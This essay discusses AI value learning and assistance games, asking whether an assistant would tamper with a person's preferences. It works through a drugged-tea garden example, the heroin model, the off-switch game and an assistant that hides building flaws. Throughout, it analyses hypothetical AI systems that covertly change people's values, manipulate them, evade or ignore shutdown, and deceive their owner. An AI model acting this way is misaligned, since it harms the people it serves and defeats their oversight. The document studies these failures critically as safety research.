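The doctors asked him to choose while the stimulation was off and he could judge the options. He could live in a nursing home, clear-headed but bedridden, or on a psychiatric ward, manic but able to move. He chose the ward and was then legally committed.

If someone had asked him years earlier whether a machine should be allowed to take away his judgement, he might well have said no. He would have meant it, but his answer would have been a poor guide to what he chose when the alternative was spending his life in bed. To assess premise 3, we need to know how people rank their objection against particular alternatives, and we can't learn that from a general question about tampering.

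His motives are also uncertain. Richter (2026), in *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces*, contrasts two philosophers' readings of such a choice. Felicitas Kraemer explains it by the patient's wish to be authentic, while Walter Glannon discusses it in terms of autonomy. Richter considers such readings somewhat speculative, since Kraemer's rests on one patient's testimony. If the man felt more like himself when manic, he may have partly wanted the mania, rather than only accepting it so that he could move.

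He had, however, agreed to the change. If his doctors had secretly turned up the current for the same reasons, he would have ended up on the same ward in the same condition, but most people would think the doctors had wronged him. The case is good evidence that people will trade away their present values and even their judgement, but it gives no reason to think they will let others make that trade for them.

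When a person welcomes the result, her objection to the method has to be stronger to stop the assistant. The weeding drug improved the owner's garden by 2 points, so an objection worth more than 2 was enough. If becoming someone who enjoys weeding is worth another 3 to her, her objection to the secret dose has to be worth more than 5. Franklin and colleagues warn that a weak meta-preference should not automatically override a strong first-order preference. For instance, a mild dislike of mood-altering medicine is a poor reason to leave someone in misery.

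Patients also welcome some changes they did not choose. *Clarifying the Normative Significance of ‘Personality Changes’ Following Deep Brain Stimulation* discusses interviews with people whose character shifted after deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease. Some felt powerless and diminished, while others felt the treatment had restored parts of themselves that the disease had taken away. In *Ethische overwegingen bij de behandeling van psychiatrische aandoeningen met diepe hersenstimulatie*, a Dutch article on the ethics of using the treatment in psychiatry, Leentjens, Horstkötter and de Wert (2017) conclude that doctors should ask whether patients find a change of identity disruptive or liberating.

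That is a sensible question for patients who agreed to surgery, but the owner would also call her new love of bare earth liberating. *Becoming more oneself?*, a study of people who had the treatment for obsessive-compulsive disorder, gives a reason to ask for more than approval. Its participants cared whether they had become more or less themselves, and someone can become more like the person she would like to be without becoming more herself. Asking whether she has become more herself helps only if she can still remember and value the person she was.

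### Choosing for a self with different values

Unlike most people who choose a change in themselves, the man with the stimulator had lived in both states. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that people without such experience cannot make a rational choice in the usual way, which is to imagine what each outcome would be like, give it a value and pick the best. Some experiences are epistemically transformative, which means that nobody can know what they are like without having them. Some of these, possibly including having a first child, are also personally transformative, which means that they change what a person cares about most.

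Paul gives the example of a chance to become a vampire. All your friends have already done it, and they tell you that they love it and that no human could understand. But the change has altered their values, so it is unclear how much their reports should count for someone who still has human values. You could instead go by the evidence of how satisfied people are afterwards, but Paul replies that this means giving up on choosing from your own point of view. She suggests choosing according to whether you want to discover what the new life is like and who you will become.

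This weakens one part of the owner's objection. She has never been perfectly content with bare earth, so she can't object that it would feel bad, and it probably wouldn't. But she can still reject it because she cares about having a garden, however she would feel without one. She can also still object to the method, since she needn't know what that contentment is like to mind that someone else chose it for her. On Paul's account, too, it is her choice whether to find out.

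Richard Pettigrew, another philosopher, thinks that a person can choose rationally in such cases. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), he proposes that she should treat her past, present and future selves somewhat like members of a group and maximise a weighted average of their values. He leaves room for people to weight their selves differently. In a simple version with only a present and a future self, let $w$ be the weight of the present one. The owner now scores the drug at −20 and would score it at 10 once drugged, while both selves would score the garden at 6 if she stayed undrugged. The drug is then the better choice if

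$$-20w + 10(1-w) > 6$$

which is true when $w$ is below about 0.13. Her present objection prevails as long as her present self has more than about 13 per cent of the say. If she counted eight seasons of herself equally, the first would have only 12.5 per cent, and the drug would win.

Pettigrew's approach suits decisions such as whether to take up a demanding career, where a person chooses for herself and each later self has some claim on her. It is less obviously suited to an assistant that can produce the later selves whose values it then counts. The owner could reasonably give no weight to a self that exists only because someone drugged her, but that assumes the drugging is objectionable, which the weighting was supposed to help assess.

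Paul and Pettigrew both describe people who choose for themselves whether to become a different person. They disagree about how someone should make that choice, which can be difficult even for a careful person with no assistant influencing her.

### Which methods people object to

In both the strawberry and the heroin case from *Reward functions and updating assumptions can hide a multitude of sins*, someone says no before she has tried the thing and yes afterwards, so her answers cannot explain why people judge the two cases differently. It helps to vary the method as well:

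| | Strawberries | Heroin |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The AI openly persuades her to try it | Most people would allow this | Most people would object |
| The AI forces it on her or hides it in her food | Most people would object, even if she ends up with a new favourite fruit | Most people would object strongly |

The entries in the top row differ because of the result, and those in the strawberry column differ because of the method, so people seem to have meta-preferences about both. The post adds that an AI should not forbid her to learn how her tastes develop, either. People who want protection from heroin do not want to keep all their present tastes forever.

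People don't object to every deliberate attempt to shape what they value. Kanwal and Tran point to moral education, which aims to make children fairer and more tolerant, and to public health campaigns meant to weaken the desire to smoke. A ban on shaping preferences would rule out both.

People don't always object to having their values changed chemically, since some choose to drink. *Humans Are Embedded Agents Too* gives the example of someone who drinks to lower her inhibitions at a party. She knows roughly what the alcohol will do and when it will wear off, but she may still sincerely regret the evening the next day and drink again the following weekend. An assistant could cite her regret as evidence that she objects to drinking, or her next drink as evidence that she doesn't.

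People have the strongest grounds for objecting to having their values changed when it is done secretly. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, define covertness as the degree to which a person is unaware of how a system is trying to change her behaviour, beliefs or preferences. If she doesn't know about the influence, she cannot consent to it and may be unable to resist it. Doctors need a patient's informed consent before they treat her, even when they are sure the treatment would help. Franklin and colleagues cite Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, then a draft, which prohibits subliminal techniques that distort people's behaviour in harmful ways. They also cite the philosopher Ben Colburn, who argues that subliminal influence interferes with autonomy because it keeps people from correctly understanding why they want what they want.

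These laws and arguments don't measure what is in anybody's θ, but such rules would be odd if most people were indifferent to covert, involuntary changes to their values. Premise 3 is therefore plausible for the drug in the tea, and the objection is probably strong, at least when only a tidy garden is at stake. The rules give less support to the premise for the weeding drug, because a ban on only harmful distortions might not cover a secret change that left the owner better off by her own standards.

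It is harder still to tell whether people object to gradual change. Suppose the assistant openly praises bare ground a little more each spring, and after ten years the owner prefers her yard that way. She heard every remark and could have disagreed with any of them, but she might have refused if the assistant had announced the whole plan at the start. Carroll, Chan and colleagues reject counting every large departure from a person's original tastes as harm, because people change even when nobody manipulates them, and many of the changes are good for them. We therefore can't infer from a firm objection to the drug in the tea whether she would object to the ten years of praise.

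### Methods nobody has imagined

Most people know what they think of drugs and brain surgery as ways to change values, but an assistant might find a method they have never had to consider. Armstrong (2017), in *New circumstances, new values?*, asks whether there is anything wrong with a pleasant ten-minute conversation with someone who disagrees with us. Almost everyone would say no. Most people would say it is wrong to brainwash someone into obeying any order and betraying all her former ideals. Armstrong then asks what happens if the conversation and the brainwashing are the same thing.

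An AI might be able to rewrite most people's goals in a ten-minute conversation, which no human can do. Armstrong notes that people have fallen in love in less time than that, and that nobody knows how hard such a change is to bring about. If a person's meta-preferences (their preferences about how their values change) concern only methods, the conversation is acceptable because it is only talk. Objecting to the size of the change would rule the conversation out, but it would also rule out an honest argument that reverses someone's politics in half an hour.

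A better rule might depend on why the talk changed the owner's mind. A good argument for gravel is hard to turn into an equally good argument for roses. If the assistant could have made her want roses, or a car park, with a different ten-minute talk, her new opinion reflects the assistant's choice and is little evidence of which yard is best. This test fits the difference between persuasion and tampering, but she could not easily apply it, since she hears only one talk.

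She may not notice anything wrong, either. Meier and D'Sa report that people who receive brain stimulation often cannot tell its effects from their own reasoning, and fit both into a story that seems coherent to them. Someone whom the assistant had talked into loving bare earth might give sensible reasons for it and believe them. She would then fail to meet Colburn's requirement that people understand why they have their preferences, without knowing it.

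Armstrong concludes that people's stated preferences, revealed preferences and even meta-preferences won't be enough to guide an AI here. The owner agrees to a ten-minute conversation partly because of what she thinks conversations can do. She might object at once if she understood what this one would do to her, and a defender of premise 3 can say that her θ already contains that objection. But a survey about talking to an AI would not reveal it, because people would answer based on the conversations they know. The assistant could explain the new method and ask her directly, but it would have to do so in a conversation, which could itself influence her answer.

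## The circularity objection

The owner's θ may already contain an objection to the tea, and even to a conversation she has never thought to fear, but the assistant cannot observe θ directly. Premise 4 is that the assistant's prior and its model of the human let it find out that tampering ranks below another available action.

Critics object that this argument assumes what it is meant to show. The assistant will respect the owner's wish to be left unaltered only if its prior allows for that wish and its model of humans leads it to interpret the evidence for it correctly. Designers who could supply both would already have done the hardest part of learning what people want. *Reward functions and updating assumptions can hide a multitude of sins* describes this as solving "the human preferences problem" by first solving it: an assistant could avoid pushing people into things they would rather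 avoid if it could work out what those things are.

### The garden when the assistant is unsure

Suppose the assistant thinks the owner is one of two types. With probability $w$ she is averse to tampering and scores the drug at −20, as before. Otherwise she cares only about being content, however that comes about, and scores the drug at 10. Both types score a new garden at 6. The drug's expected reward is then

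$$-20w + 10(1-w) = 10 - 30w$$

which is more than 6 when $w$ is below 2/15, or about 13 per cent. The arithmetic is the same as for Pettigrew's present and future selves, but $w$ is now a probability and not a share of the say.

If $w$ starts at 0.05, the drug is worth 8.5 and the assistant prefers it to gardening. Now let the assistant mention its plan first. If an averse owner would protest 90 per cent of the time and the other type 10 per cent of the time, a protest changes $w$ to

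$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.9}{0.05 \times 0.9 + 0.95 \times 0.1} \approx 0.32$$

The drug is then worth only about 0.4, so the assistant builds the garden.

It also has a reason to mention the plan. It expects her to protest 14 per cent of the time, in which case it builds and scores 6. Otherwise it gives her the drug, for an expected score of 9.83. The average is 9.29, which is 0.79 more than it would expect from drugging her without telling her. It will therefore mention the plan unless doing so lowers its score by more than 0.79. One in ten averse owners says nothing, however, and still gets the drug.

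All of this depends on numbers that the assistant had before it met her:

| $w$ at the start | Who protests | $w$ after a protest | What the assistant then does |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | Averse owners, nine times as often as the others | 0.32 | Builds the garden |
| 0.05 | Both types equally often | 0.05 | Drugs her |
| 0.01 | Averse owners, nine times as often as the others | 0.08 | Drugs her |
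| 0 | Either type, at any rate | 0 | Drugs her |

The owner says no in every row, but only the first assistant complies. In the third row, if the assistant could ask only once, it would not ask, because neither answer would change what it did. In the last row, no amount of evidence can change what the assistant does.

The strength of the drug also matters when the assistant is unsure of θ, though it made no difference when the assistant knew θ. If a contentment-only owner would score a stronger drug at 1,000, the unsure assistant gives it to the owner unless $w$ is above about 97 per cent. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, compare this to Pascal's wager, because an agent may act on an unlikely reward function if the gain would be large enough. The assistant can't learn whether the right figure is 10 or 1,000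 by watching the owner, because under the Boltzmann model someone who cares a hundred times as much and chooses a hundredth as reliably behaves exactly the same. The designers therefore have to decide how the scales of different θs compare.

### How forced heroin comes to look welcome

A prior that seems sensible can still lead to tampering. *Heroin model AI manipulates unmanipulatable reward* shows this with an AI that can either force heroin on someone or leave him alone. If the AI forces it on him, he will desperately seek more, and if it doesn't, he will take moderate steps to avoid it.

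The AI considers simple preferences, which range from strongly wanting heroin to strongly not wanting it, and compound preferences, which depend on what the AI does. For example, a person might strongly want heroin if someone has forced it on them, but mildly dislike it otherwise. The AI's prior assigns 90 per cent probability to the two simple kinds of dislike. The AI models people as rational, so it assumes they always act on their preferences.

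At first the AI refrains. Then, before acting, it learns how people react to heroin. Under its model of humans, only the compound preference fits both reactions, so the probability of that preference rises to 1, however small it was before. Under that preference, forced heroin scores 2 and being left alone scores 1.

| What the AI knows and assumes | Expected reward from forcing heroin | Expected reward from leaving him alone |
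| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing yet about how people react | at most −1.15 | at least 1.15 |
| Both reactions, and that people are always rational | 2 | 1 |
| Both reactions, and that forced heroin makes anyone seek more | at most −0.45 | 1 |

The last row uses the correct human model. Anybody would seek more heroin after a forced dose, so the craving isn't evidence of what this person wanted. His avoidance is still evidence, so the AI continues to believe he dislikes heroin.

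The AI in the middle row has not steered its own learning. It treats his preference as a fixed fact that it cannot influence, which is all that premise 2 requires. It can also reach its conclusion without giving anyone heroin, because knowing how people would react is enough. It treats people worse as its predictions of them improve. Shah agreed, in a reply to *Reward functions and updating assumptions can hide a multitude of sins*, that considering every possible reward function while assuming that people are rational would be "very strange and probably unsafe".

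The same reasoning applies to the tea. Suppose an owner asks for a garden today but would praise her bare yard once drugged. Her behaviour fits a θ under which gardens are better for undrugged owners and bare earth is better for drugged ones. If that θ scores the drugged outcome higher, her protest today is not evidence against that θ, which already predicts the protest.

A reader of *Heroin model AI manipulates unmanipulatable reward* asked why the addict's craving should mean that heroin is good for him, when it could equally mean that going without it has become unbearable. On that reading, the forced dose leaves him worse off, even though his behavior is the same. Another exchange under the post uses the example of someone who is given one sock and then looks for another, which has the same formal structure as the heroin case but worries nobody.

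### Why more data cannot supply the human model

The designer has to specify the assistant's human model, which describes how likely each statement or action is for each θ. Everitt and colleagues explain that the assistant cannot learn this from any data within the model, because it never observes θ or the rewards that follow from it. By contrast, it can learn how watering affects seeds by watering some and seeing what comes up.

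Suppose the assistant has met thousands of owners and found that 14 per cent of them protest at the idea of the drug. Three explanations could fit this figure. Perhaps 5 per cent are averse to the drug, and they protest 90 per cent of the time while the others protest 10 per cent of the time. Perhaps 14 per cent are averse and always protest, while the others never do. Or perhaps everyone is averse, but most people are too polite to say so. In the first two cases, the assistant will drug those who stay silent, but in the third it should drug nobody. Meeting another million owners would make the 14 per cent estimate more precise, but it wouldn't show which explanation is right.

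People avoid this circularity because they already know a lot about what behaviour means. If someone keeps going back to a restaurant for the same hot pot, she probably likes it. *Reward functions and updating assumptions can hide a multitude of sins* points out that her visits are much weaker evidence of this if she owes money to the mobster who owns the place. The visits are the same in both cases, so an observer must already know how debt affects people's choices to interpret them.

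Looking inside her head does not remove the difficulty, because the same brain activity could reflect a goal or an unwanted tic. Hadfield-Menell told Filan that the problem also arises when a person does something that looks bad by the machine's best estimate of her goals. She may have made a mistake, or the estimate may omit something she cares about, and in at least some cases the machine cannot distinguish the two. Which explanation it favors depends on its joint prior over people's goals and the ways they pursue them. *How should AIs update a prior over human preferences* argues that such a joint prior is essentially the missing assumptions under another name.

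*From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves a theorem that makes part of this exact. It considers an observer who sees which options a person tries but not how they turn out. For example, the person might be a gardener who tries different tomato varieties and overlooks half of her successes. A variety that thrives 80 per cent of the time then seems to her to thrive 40 per cent of the time. She will make the same planting choices as an unbiased gardener whose variety really does thrive 40 per cent of the time, provided both start with the same beliefs and choose in the same way. No method that uses only her choices can do better than guessing which gardener she is, and however long the observer watches, the probability it assigns to her being the biased one stays the same. This corresponds to the row of the table where both types protest equally often.

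Experiments can help in some cases. Biechy and colleagues prove that an observer can detect confirmation bias by making an option fail many times in a row. A person with this bias discounts disappointing results that contradict their expectations. An unbiased gardener gives up on the tomato, while a biased one who is confident enough in it keeps planting it. But the test can miss a fixed bias, because a gardener who overlooks successes and notices every failure would react to a run of failures just as an unbiased one does. The assistant would also have to spoil the gardener's plants on purpose to learn how her mind works, and she might well resent that.

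An assistant could avoid the tomato problem by counting the tomatoes itself. It has no comparable way to check θ.

### Values and biases that predict the same behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann prove a more general result. They split a person into a reward function $R$, which is what she wants, and a planner $p$, which turns wants into behaviour and contains all her rationality and biases. A pair is compatible with her behaviour, or policy, $\pi$ if

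$$p(R) = \pi$$

Any behaviour is compatible with any reward function under some planner. The proof takes one line, since one can always choose a planner that produces that behaviour whatever the person wants. It assumes that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so further observation cannot help.

Several very different accounts of the owner therefore predict exactly the same behaviour, both before and after the tea:

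| How she turns wants into actions | What she wants |
| --- | --- |
| Fairly sensibly, until a drug overrides her | A garden, and no tampering |
| Perfectly | Whatever she happens to do, including praising bare earth once drugged |
| As badly as possible | The opposite of whatever she happens to do |
| The same way whatever she wants | Nothing |

When theories fit the data equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this does not help here. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and a reward function. A program for any compatible pair must contain enough information to produce her behaviour, and turning that behaviour into one of the last three rows takes only a few more instructions. Those rows are therefore among the simplest compatible pairs in any reasonable programming language. Reversing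 both the planner and the reward in the first row also gives a compatible pair that is about as simple, but in which she wants the opposite.

They argue less formally that the first row is more complicated than the others. It has to specify the size of every bias and explain, for example, why an irrelevant number seems to sway what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. This argument is a plausible conjecture. Shah accepted the basic difficulty on Filan's podcast AXRP (2020), saying that a system that tried to learn biases and rewards together without further assumptions would produce "nonsense".

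In physics, having several theories with identical predictions is harmless. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* describes a theory in which invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. No evidence could ever distinguish the two theories, but an engineer could use either. Two accounts of someone's preferences can also predict her behaviour equally well, yet an AI would treat her very differently depending on which one it maximised. A reader of the post gives the example of an AI that decides people want heroin and are making a mistake by not trying it.

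Tampering falls into this gap. Armstrong describes a simple machine that presses one button until an outsider flips a switch, after which it presses another. Reading the machine's whole program does not reveal whether flipping the switch is like coercive brain surgery, like releasing it from tiresome social obligations or like changing what gives it pleasure. An assistant could likewise understand the chemistry of the tea perfectly without knowing which kind of change the tea causes.

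Given the right reward function, Armstrong and Mindermann can define tampering as overriding a person, which an agent does when it puts her in a situation where her behaviour does badly by her own reward function. The drugged owner has clearly been overridden. But the definition has no natural zero, so failing to make her perfectly rational also counts as overriding her. An agent that served an imperfectly rational owner would even gain by taking over her decisions, if only to make her pursue her own goals better. Armstrong and Mindermann concede that the definition does not yet capture mental integrity or self-determination, which her objection to tampering is about.

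### Plain speech and other evidence

Defenders can answer that the assistant would have much more evidence than one protest. People refuse drugs they don't want, prosecute those who secretly drug others and expect doctors to ask before operating. If each independent piece of evidence is nine times more likely when the owner is averse, the assistant needs only one piece when $w$ starts at 5 per cent, three when it starts at one in a thousand and six when it starts at one in a million. So even a very inaccurate prior need not do lasting harm, as long as it is not zero and the assistant gathers the evidence before acting.

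This answers much of the objection, because designers do not have to guess $w$ correctly. But the evidence has to be independent, since a thousand refusals that all come from a general dislike of strange drinks may provide little more evidence than one.

Speech is especially useful because people can talk about situations that have not happened. The owner can say, "Don't drug me, even if I would thank you for it later." *Reward functions and updating assumptions can hide a multitude of sins* quotes comments in which Charlie Steiner points out that someone who knew heroin was best for her would try to say so to an assistant she was cooperating with. If the owner's θ favoured being drugged into loving bare earth, and she knew this, she would ask for the drug. Her refusal is then strong evidence against the compound preference that caused the trouble in the heroin example, where the person had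 no way to say what he thought of being forced.

The post's author agrees that this makes assistance games slightly safer but expects it to matter little for a superintelligent assistant. Such an assistant could predict what the human would say in every circumstance, including how to phrase the question so that she says yes before the drug or no after it. It would still have to decide which answers to believe. If it also assumes that she knows her own θ and always reports it, it will need increasingly strange θs to explain why her answers conflict.

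A comment on *This should cause CIRL to have motivated and manipulative learning* describes an alternative to taking people at their word, in which the assistant needs a model of how preferences lead to statements and should update on a statement as it would on any other evidence. Treating people as perfectly reliable means assuming that nothing can influence what they say, which would make the drugged owner's praise of bare earth as trustworthy as her original request. Plain speech helps a great deal if the assistant's model of her gives more weight to what she said before the tea than after it, and the designers have to build in that weighting.

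### Assumptions that people already share

The owner's friends obviously know that she would hate being drugged, which may seem to refute the objection that behaviour alone never reveals what people want. Armstrong and Mindermann raise this point themselves. Their theorem applies to humans too, so people who agree about one another's wishes and mistakes must share assumptions that they did not learn from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these assumptions normative because they concern what counts as wanting something and as roughly rational behaviour.

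Economists have also dealt with this problem for decades. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that different combinations of rewards, beliefs and discounting of the future can produce the same choices, so researchers can't identify all three from a person's choices alone. They therefore add assumptions. For example, if they assume that a player serving in a game wants to win, they can use her choices to study her beliefs about her chances. Researchers can still learn from people's choices this way, so the need for assumptions is not by itself a reason to give up on assistance games.

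Some assumptions are easy to justify. A reader of Armstrong's post picked up a knife in his kitchen and made a sandwich instead of stabbing himself. He thought this was enough to reject the theory that he always does the opposite of what he wants, and he argued that there are plenty of natural assumptions like this. Armstrong replied that each of them rules out some reward functions but leaves a huge number of others, and that nobody has specified the assumptions in enough detail. He does not want to abandon learning from behaviour, and he describes his research as an attempt to supply what is missing.

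The reader is right that common sense can rule out the most absurd accounts, but it helps less with tampering. One theory is that the drug overrides the owner, and another is that it satisfies her. Both theories give the same account of sandwiches, knives and everything else she does on an ordinary day. They differ only on what her contentment means after she drinks the drugged tea.

Designers might not have to write the assumptions down. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) train a system to infer rewards directly from behaviour, using examples where the rewards are already known. In simulated robot tasks, it inferred rewards well even from very poor demonstrations. With enough data, its inferences approach the best possible, provided that the behaviour it is used on comes from the same distribution as its training examples.

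Experimenters know the reward for a robot arm reaching towards a target because they chose it. In the owner's case, somebody would have to label the examples, including some of drugged people who say they are happy. Anyone who shares the usual assumptions could easily label those as bad outcomes, and the system could learn those assumptions from the labels. But a new method of changing people's minds could produce behaviour unlike anything in the training data, in which case the guarantee would no longer apply.

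### Being unsure about the human model too

A broad prior is easier to write than a correct one. Hadfield-Menell told Filan that designers preparing for the worst case should probably consider as broad a set of possible goals as they can, but the assistant then needs more information before it can be useful. In the garden, a broad prior would mean making sure that $w$ is above zero without claiming to know its value.

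The assistant can be unsure about the human model in the same way. Suppose it gives equal weight to two models. In the first, averse owners protest 90 per cent of the time and the others 10 per cent of the time, as before. In the second, protests are uninformative because both types protest equally often. Suppose too that, given her type and the true model, each protest is independent of the others. The outcome depends on how often the second model has people protesting:

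| Protests so far, with no silences | $w$ if the second model has everyone protesting half the time | $w$ if it has everyone always protesting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 5% | 5% |
| 1 | 11% | 8.3% |
| 2 | 18% | 8.6% |
| 3 | 26% | 8.3% |
| 10 | 95% | 6.6% |

In the middle column, two protests raise $w$ above 13 per cent, the threshold that protects her. A long run of protests is unlikely if people protest only half the time, so the assistant comes to trust the first model and concludes that she is averse. In the last column, $w$ never reaches that threshold. The more consistently she protests, the more the assistant believes that everybody always protests, and it drugs her after ten protests just as it would after one.

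The assistant can therefore start with broad uncertainty instead of an exact human model, provided the wrong models predict her behaviour worse than the right one does. This fails when a wrong model predicts it equally well or better, and Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem shows that such models always exist. The designers decide how much weight to give these models. They could reasonably give very little to one in which everyone protests whether or not they mind, but the assistant could not have learned to do this from its data, so the designers would be relying on their own judgement about people.

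### What the designers have to know in advance

Whether the circle is vicious depends on how much of the answer the designers need before they start. They need a prior that gives some weight to the possibility that the owner objects, and a human model that treats her refusal as evidence of an objection but doesn't treat her contentment after the tea as evidence against one. They also have to prevent unlikely θs with enormous rewards from dominating the assistant's decisions. They don't need to know this owner's θ, or even that she objects. Any competent designer who thought about the tea could meet the first two requirements and still leave the assistant to learn about roses, weeding and how strongly she minds. So the circle is not vicious for drugs and surgery.

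The case is much weaker for the ten-minute conversation that rewrites someone's goals. The human model would have to classify that conversation as tampering and an honest argument about gravel as persuasion. To build this distinction into the model, the designers would already need to know most of what they hoped the assistant would find out.

A general rule could replace a list of every method. *Reward functions and updating assumptions can hide a multitude of sins* mentions an AI that draws no conclusions from anything forced on people without their consent. This rule would cover the heroin, the tea and any other covert change, even one the designers had not imagined, but not the conversation, because the owner agreed to talk.

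## What the assistant does when its prior or human model is wrong

Designers who foresee the tea can prepare an assistant for it, but they will make mistakes elsewhere. They may leave out something the owner cares about, write down the wrong reward or misjudge how what she wants affects what she says and does. Researchers have worked out how several of these errors affect an assistant's behaviour. They proved theorems, simulated small games and watched people play video games, so their results apply to tampering with a person's brain only by analogy.

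### Missing features

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, study a robot that receives an order in every round and decides whether to follow it. Each possible action has features, such as its cost or the colour it adds to a yard, and its reward is a weighted sum of them:

$$R(a;\theta) = \theta_1\phi_1(a) + \theta_2\phi_2(a) + \dots + \theta_d\phi_d(a)$$

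Here $\phi_i(a)$ is how much of feature $i$ action $a$ has, and the weight $\theta_i$ is how much the human cares about that feature. The robot sees the features and infers the weights from the human's orders. In the simulations, each round offers ten actions with ten features, and the human is Boltzmann-rational with β = 0.5 (the paper's β is the reciprocal of this one, so it reports 2).

If the robot knows the right features, some disobedience benefits the human. Milli and colleagues prove that a robot that makes the best use of the human's orders never does worse on average than one that always obeys, and does better if the human sometimes errs. Once it has learned θ, it follows only the orders that are best.

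A robot whose list of features is incomplete disobeys more than it should and can earn less than a blindly obedient one. Irrelevant features do little harm. They make the robot obey more than it would with the correct list, but it still ends up with the largest possible advantage over blind obedience.

The disobedience can begin with the first order. In one example, three actions have the features (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1). No weights make the middle action the single best, so the robot never carries out an order for it. The garden can have the same structure:

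| Plan | Contentment | Tampering | Her true score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Build the garden | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Drug her | 10 | 1 | −20 |

Her weights are 1 for contentment and −30 for tampering. An assistant with only contentment on its list compares contentment levels of 0 for doing nothing, 6 for the garden and 10 for the drug. The drug is best if contentment has a positive weight, and doing nothing is best if the weight is negative, so the assistant never builds the garden, even if she orders it every day. With β at 1, the weight that makes her orders most probable is about 0.04, however often she repeats them. The assistant concludes that she likes contentment a little but gives orders almost at random, so it gives her the drug.

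Listing tampering as a feature would prevent this, and the results on surplus features suggest that doing so would hurt performance little even if she did not mind tampering. But designers can list only the features they have thought of, so Milli and colleagues propose a test for missing ones. A robot that acts on the best-fitting weights will follow its first order if any weights could justify it. The robot can therefore obey during a trial period and check whether it would have followed each order had that order come first. If it often would not have, its list is probably incomplete, and it should keep obeying. With a trial period of ten orders, the simulated robot did better than one without the test when features were missing, and just as well when none were.

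The test would work in the garden example if she asked for the garden during the trial period. But if her first ten orders are about hedges and seed, none of the options involves tampering, so the missing feature makes no difference and the assistant passes. It then stops automatically obeying her before it has faced the choice where the feature matters.

### A mistake in the reward function

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, gives a similar robot a complete list and a 10 per cent chance of a single sign error. The human's θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. A safe action is worth 1 to her, and a risky one is worth 2 − 52θ, which is either 2 or −50. A robot with the error has a plus in place of the minus, so it values the risky action at 2 or 54 and takes it whatever she orders and whatever it has learned about θ. In 5 per cent of games, the robot has the error and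 θ is 1, so she loses 50 points. Averaged over every game, that is a loss of 2.5 points, which is more than she can gain from all the other games.

An off switch might seem to be the answer, since people want one precisely for cases where something else has failed. Carey tries several versions:

| Version | What the faulty robot does | The best result the human can expect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The robot decides whether to obey the switch | Ignores it | A loss |
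| Its code forces it to obey | Shuts down | 0.9 |
| Its code forces it to obey, but it can avoid the place where the switch works | Avoids the place | A loss |
| It earns a large reward for shutting down | Shuts down, as does a robot with no fault | 0 |
| Shutting down earns whatever it would otherwise have expected | Avoids the switch if it gains even slightly by doing so | A gain or a loss, depending on that |

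If the assistant in the garden made the same mistake, it would add 30 points for tampering with an averse owner instead of subtracting them. With $w$ again the probability that she is averse, the drug would be worth 10 + 30$w$. A protest that raised $w$ from 5 to 32 per cent would raise the drug's value from 11.5 to 19.6, so the assistant would become more inclined to drug her because it had correctly learned that she minds.

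Carey notes that a wrong prior or discount rate can cause the same problem. *Biased reward-learning in CIRL* suggests that even a prior that looks harmless, such as one favouring simple explanations, might go wrong. If an AI forcibly injected someone with heroin, this prior could lead it to model the person as maximising the stimulation of their opioid receptors, because that is much simpler than any accurate description of a person.

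### How easily deference breaks down

Defenders can answer that an assistant unsure of θ would let its owner stop it. Their main support is the off-switch game, which Hadfield-Menell and others published in 2017. A robot can act, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human decide. If the action is worth $u$ to her and she is rational, she allows it only when $u$ is positive. The three choices are then worth

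$$\text{act: } \mathbb{E}[u] \qquad \text{switch off: } 0 \qquad \text{propose: } \mathbb{E}[\max(u, 0)]$$

Proposing is never worse than either alternative, so the robot can always defer.

*CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* changes three assumptions of this game, one at a time. If there are 100 rounds and two possible actions, a robot that proposes the first and hears "shut off" learns that the first action is bad. It then stays on to propose the second. A third answer, "wait", fixes this by letting the human reject one action without ending the game.

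The second change lets her make mistakes. Suppose the robot is 95 per cent sure that a plan is good and knows that people give the wrong answer one time in ten. After a "no", it is still 68 per cent sure. If a good plan would do as much good as a bad one would do harm, the robot goes ahead. The post suggests asking only about small, simple steps, which people can judge more reliably. But that makes the third assumption, that asking has no downside, much less realistic. People don't want a household robot to ask permission before it picks up each mug, so a robot that takes her time into account will sometimes act without asking.

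According to the post, the way these robots fail is somewhat reassuring, because they typically pause or gather more information and seldom carry out the plan she vetoed. The exception is the robot that overrules a "no" as a probable mistake. Failing to ask is also more harmful with the tea than with the mug. She can object after the robot picks up the wrong mug, but if it gives her the drug without asking because it is fairly sure she would welcome it, she will have no wish to object afterwards.

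A commenter on the post argues that the damage comes from a wrong human model, not from human irrationality itself. An assistant can cope with an irrational owner, the commenter says, if it knows exactly how she is irrational and its prior includes her values.

### Taking people to be too rational

Early critics of CIRL used an example about building houses to show the effect such a model can have. An assistant builds a house, and the owner either approves it or has it torn down. If the assistant works openly, 80 per cent of its houses are flawless. The owner approves those, which is worth 10 to her, and rejects the rest, which is worth 0, so an openly built house is worth 8 on average. The assistant can also hide every flaw, and then she always approves. Approving such a house is worth −100 to her if she hates manipulation and 11 if she loves it.

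CIRL assumes that the human plays her part perfectly. Under that assumption, if she hated manipulation, she would reject the deceptive house however well the assistant had hidden its flaws, and the loss would be at most the house. The assistant therefore regards deception as a low-risk way to test her tastes.

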